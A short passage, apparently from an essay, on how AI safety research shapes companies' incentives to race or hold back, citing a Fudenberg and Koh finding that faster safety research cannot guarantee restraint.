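So safety research makes restraint more attractive if it lets careful companies move faster, but makes racing more attractive if it only makes recklessness less dangerous. Many projects probably do some of both. A better safety test, for example, shortens the delay for a company that waits for the results but does nothing for one that ignores them. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research can't guarantee restraint. Even if it advances almost as fast as the companies can, at some levels of risk two companies that expect each other to race will both do so.
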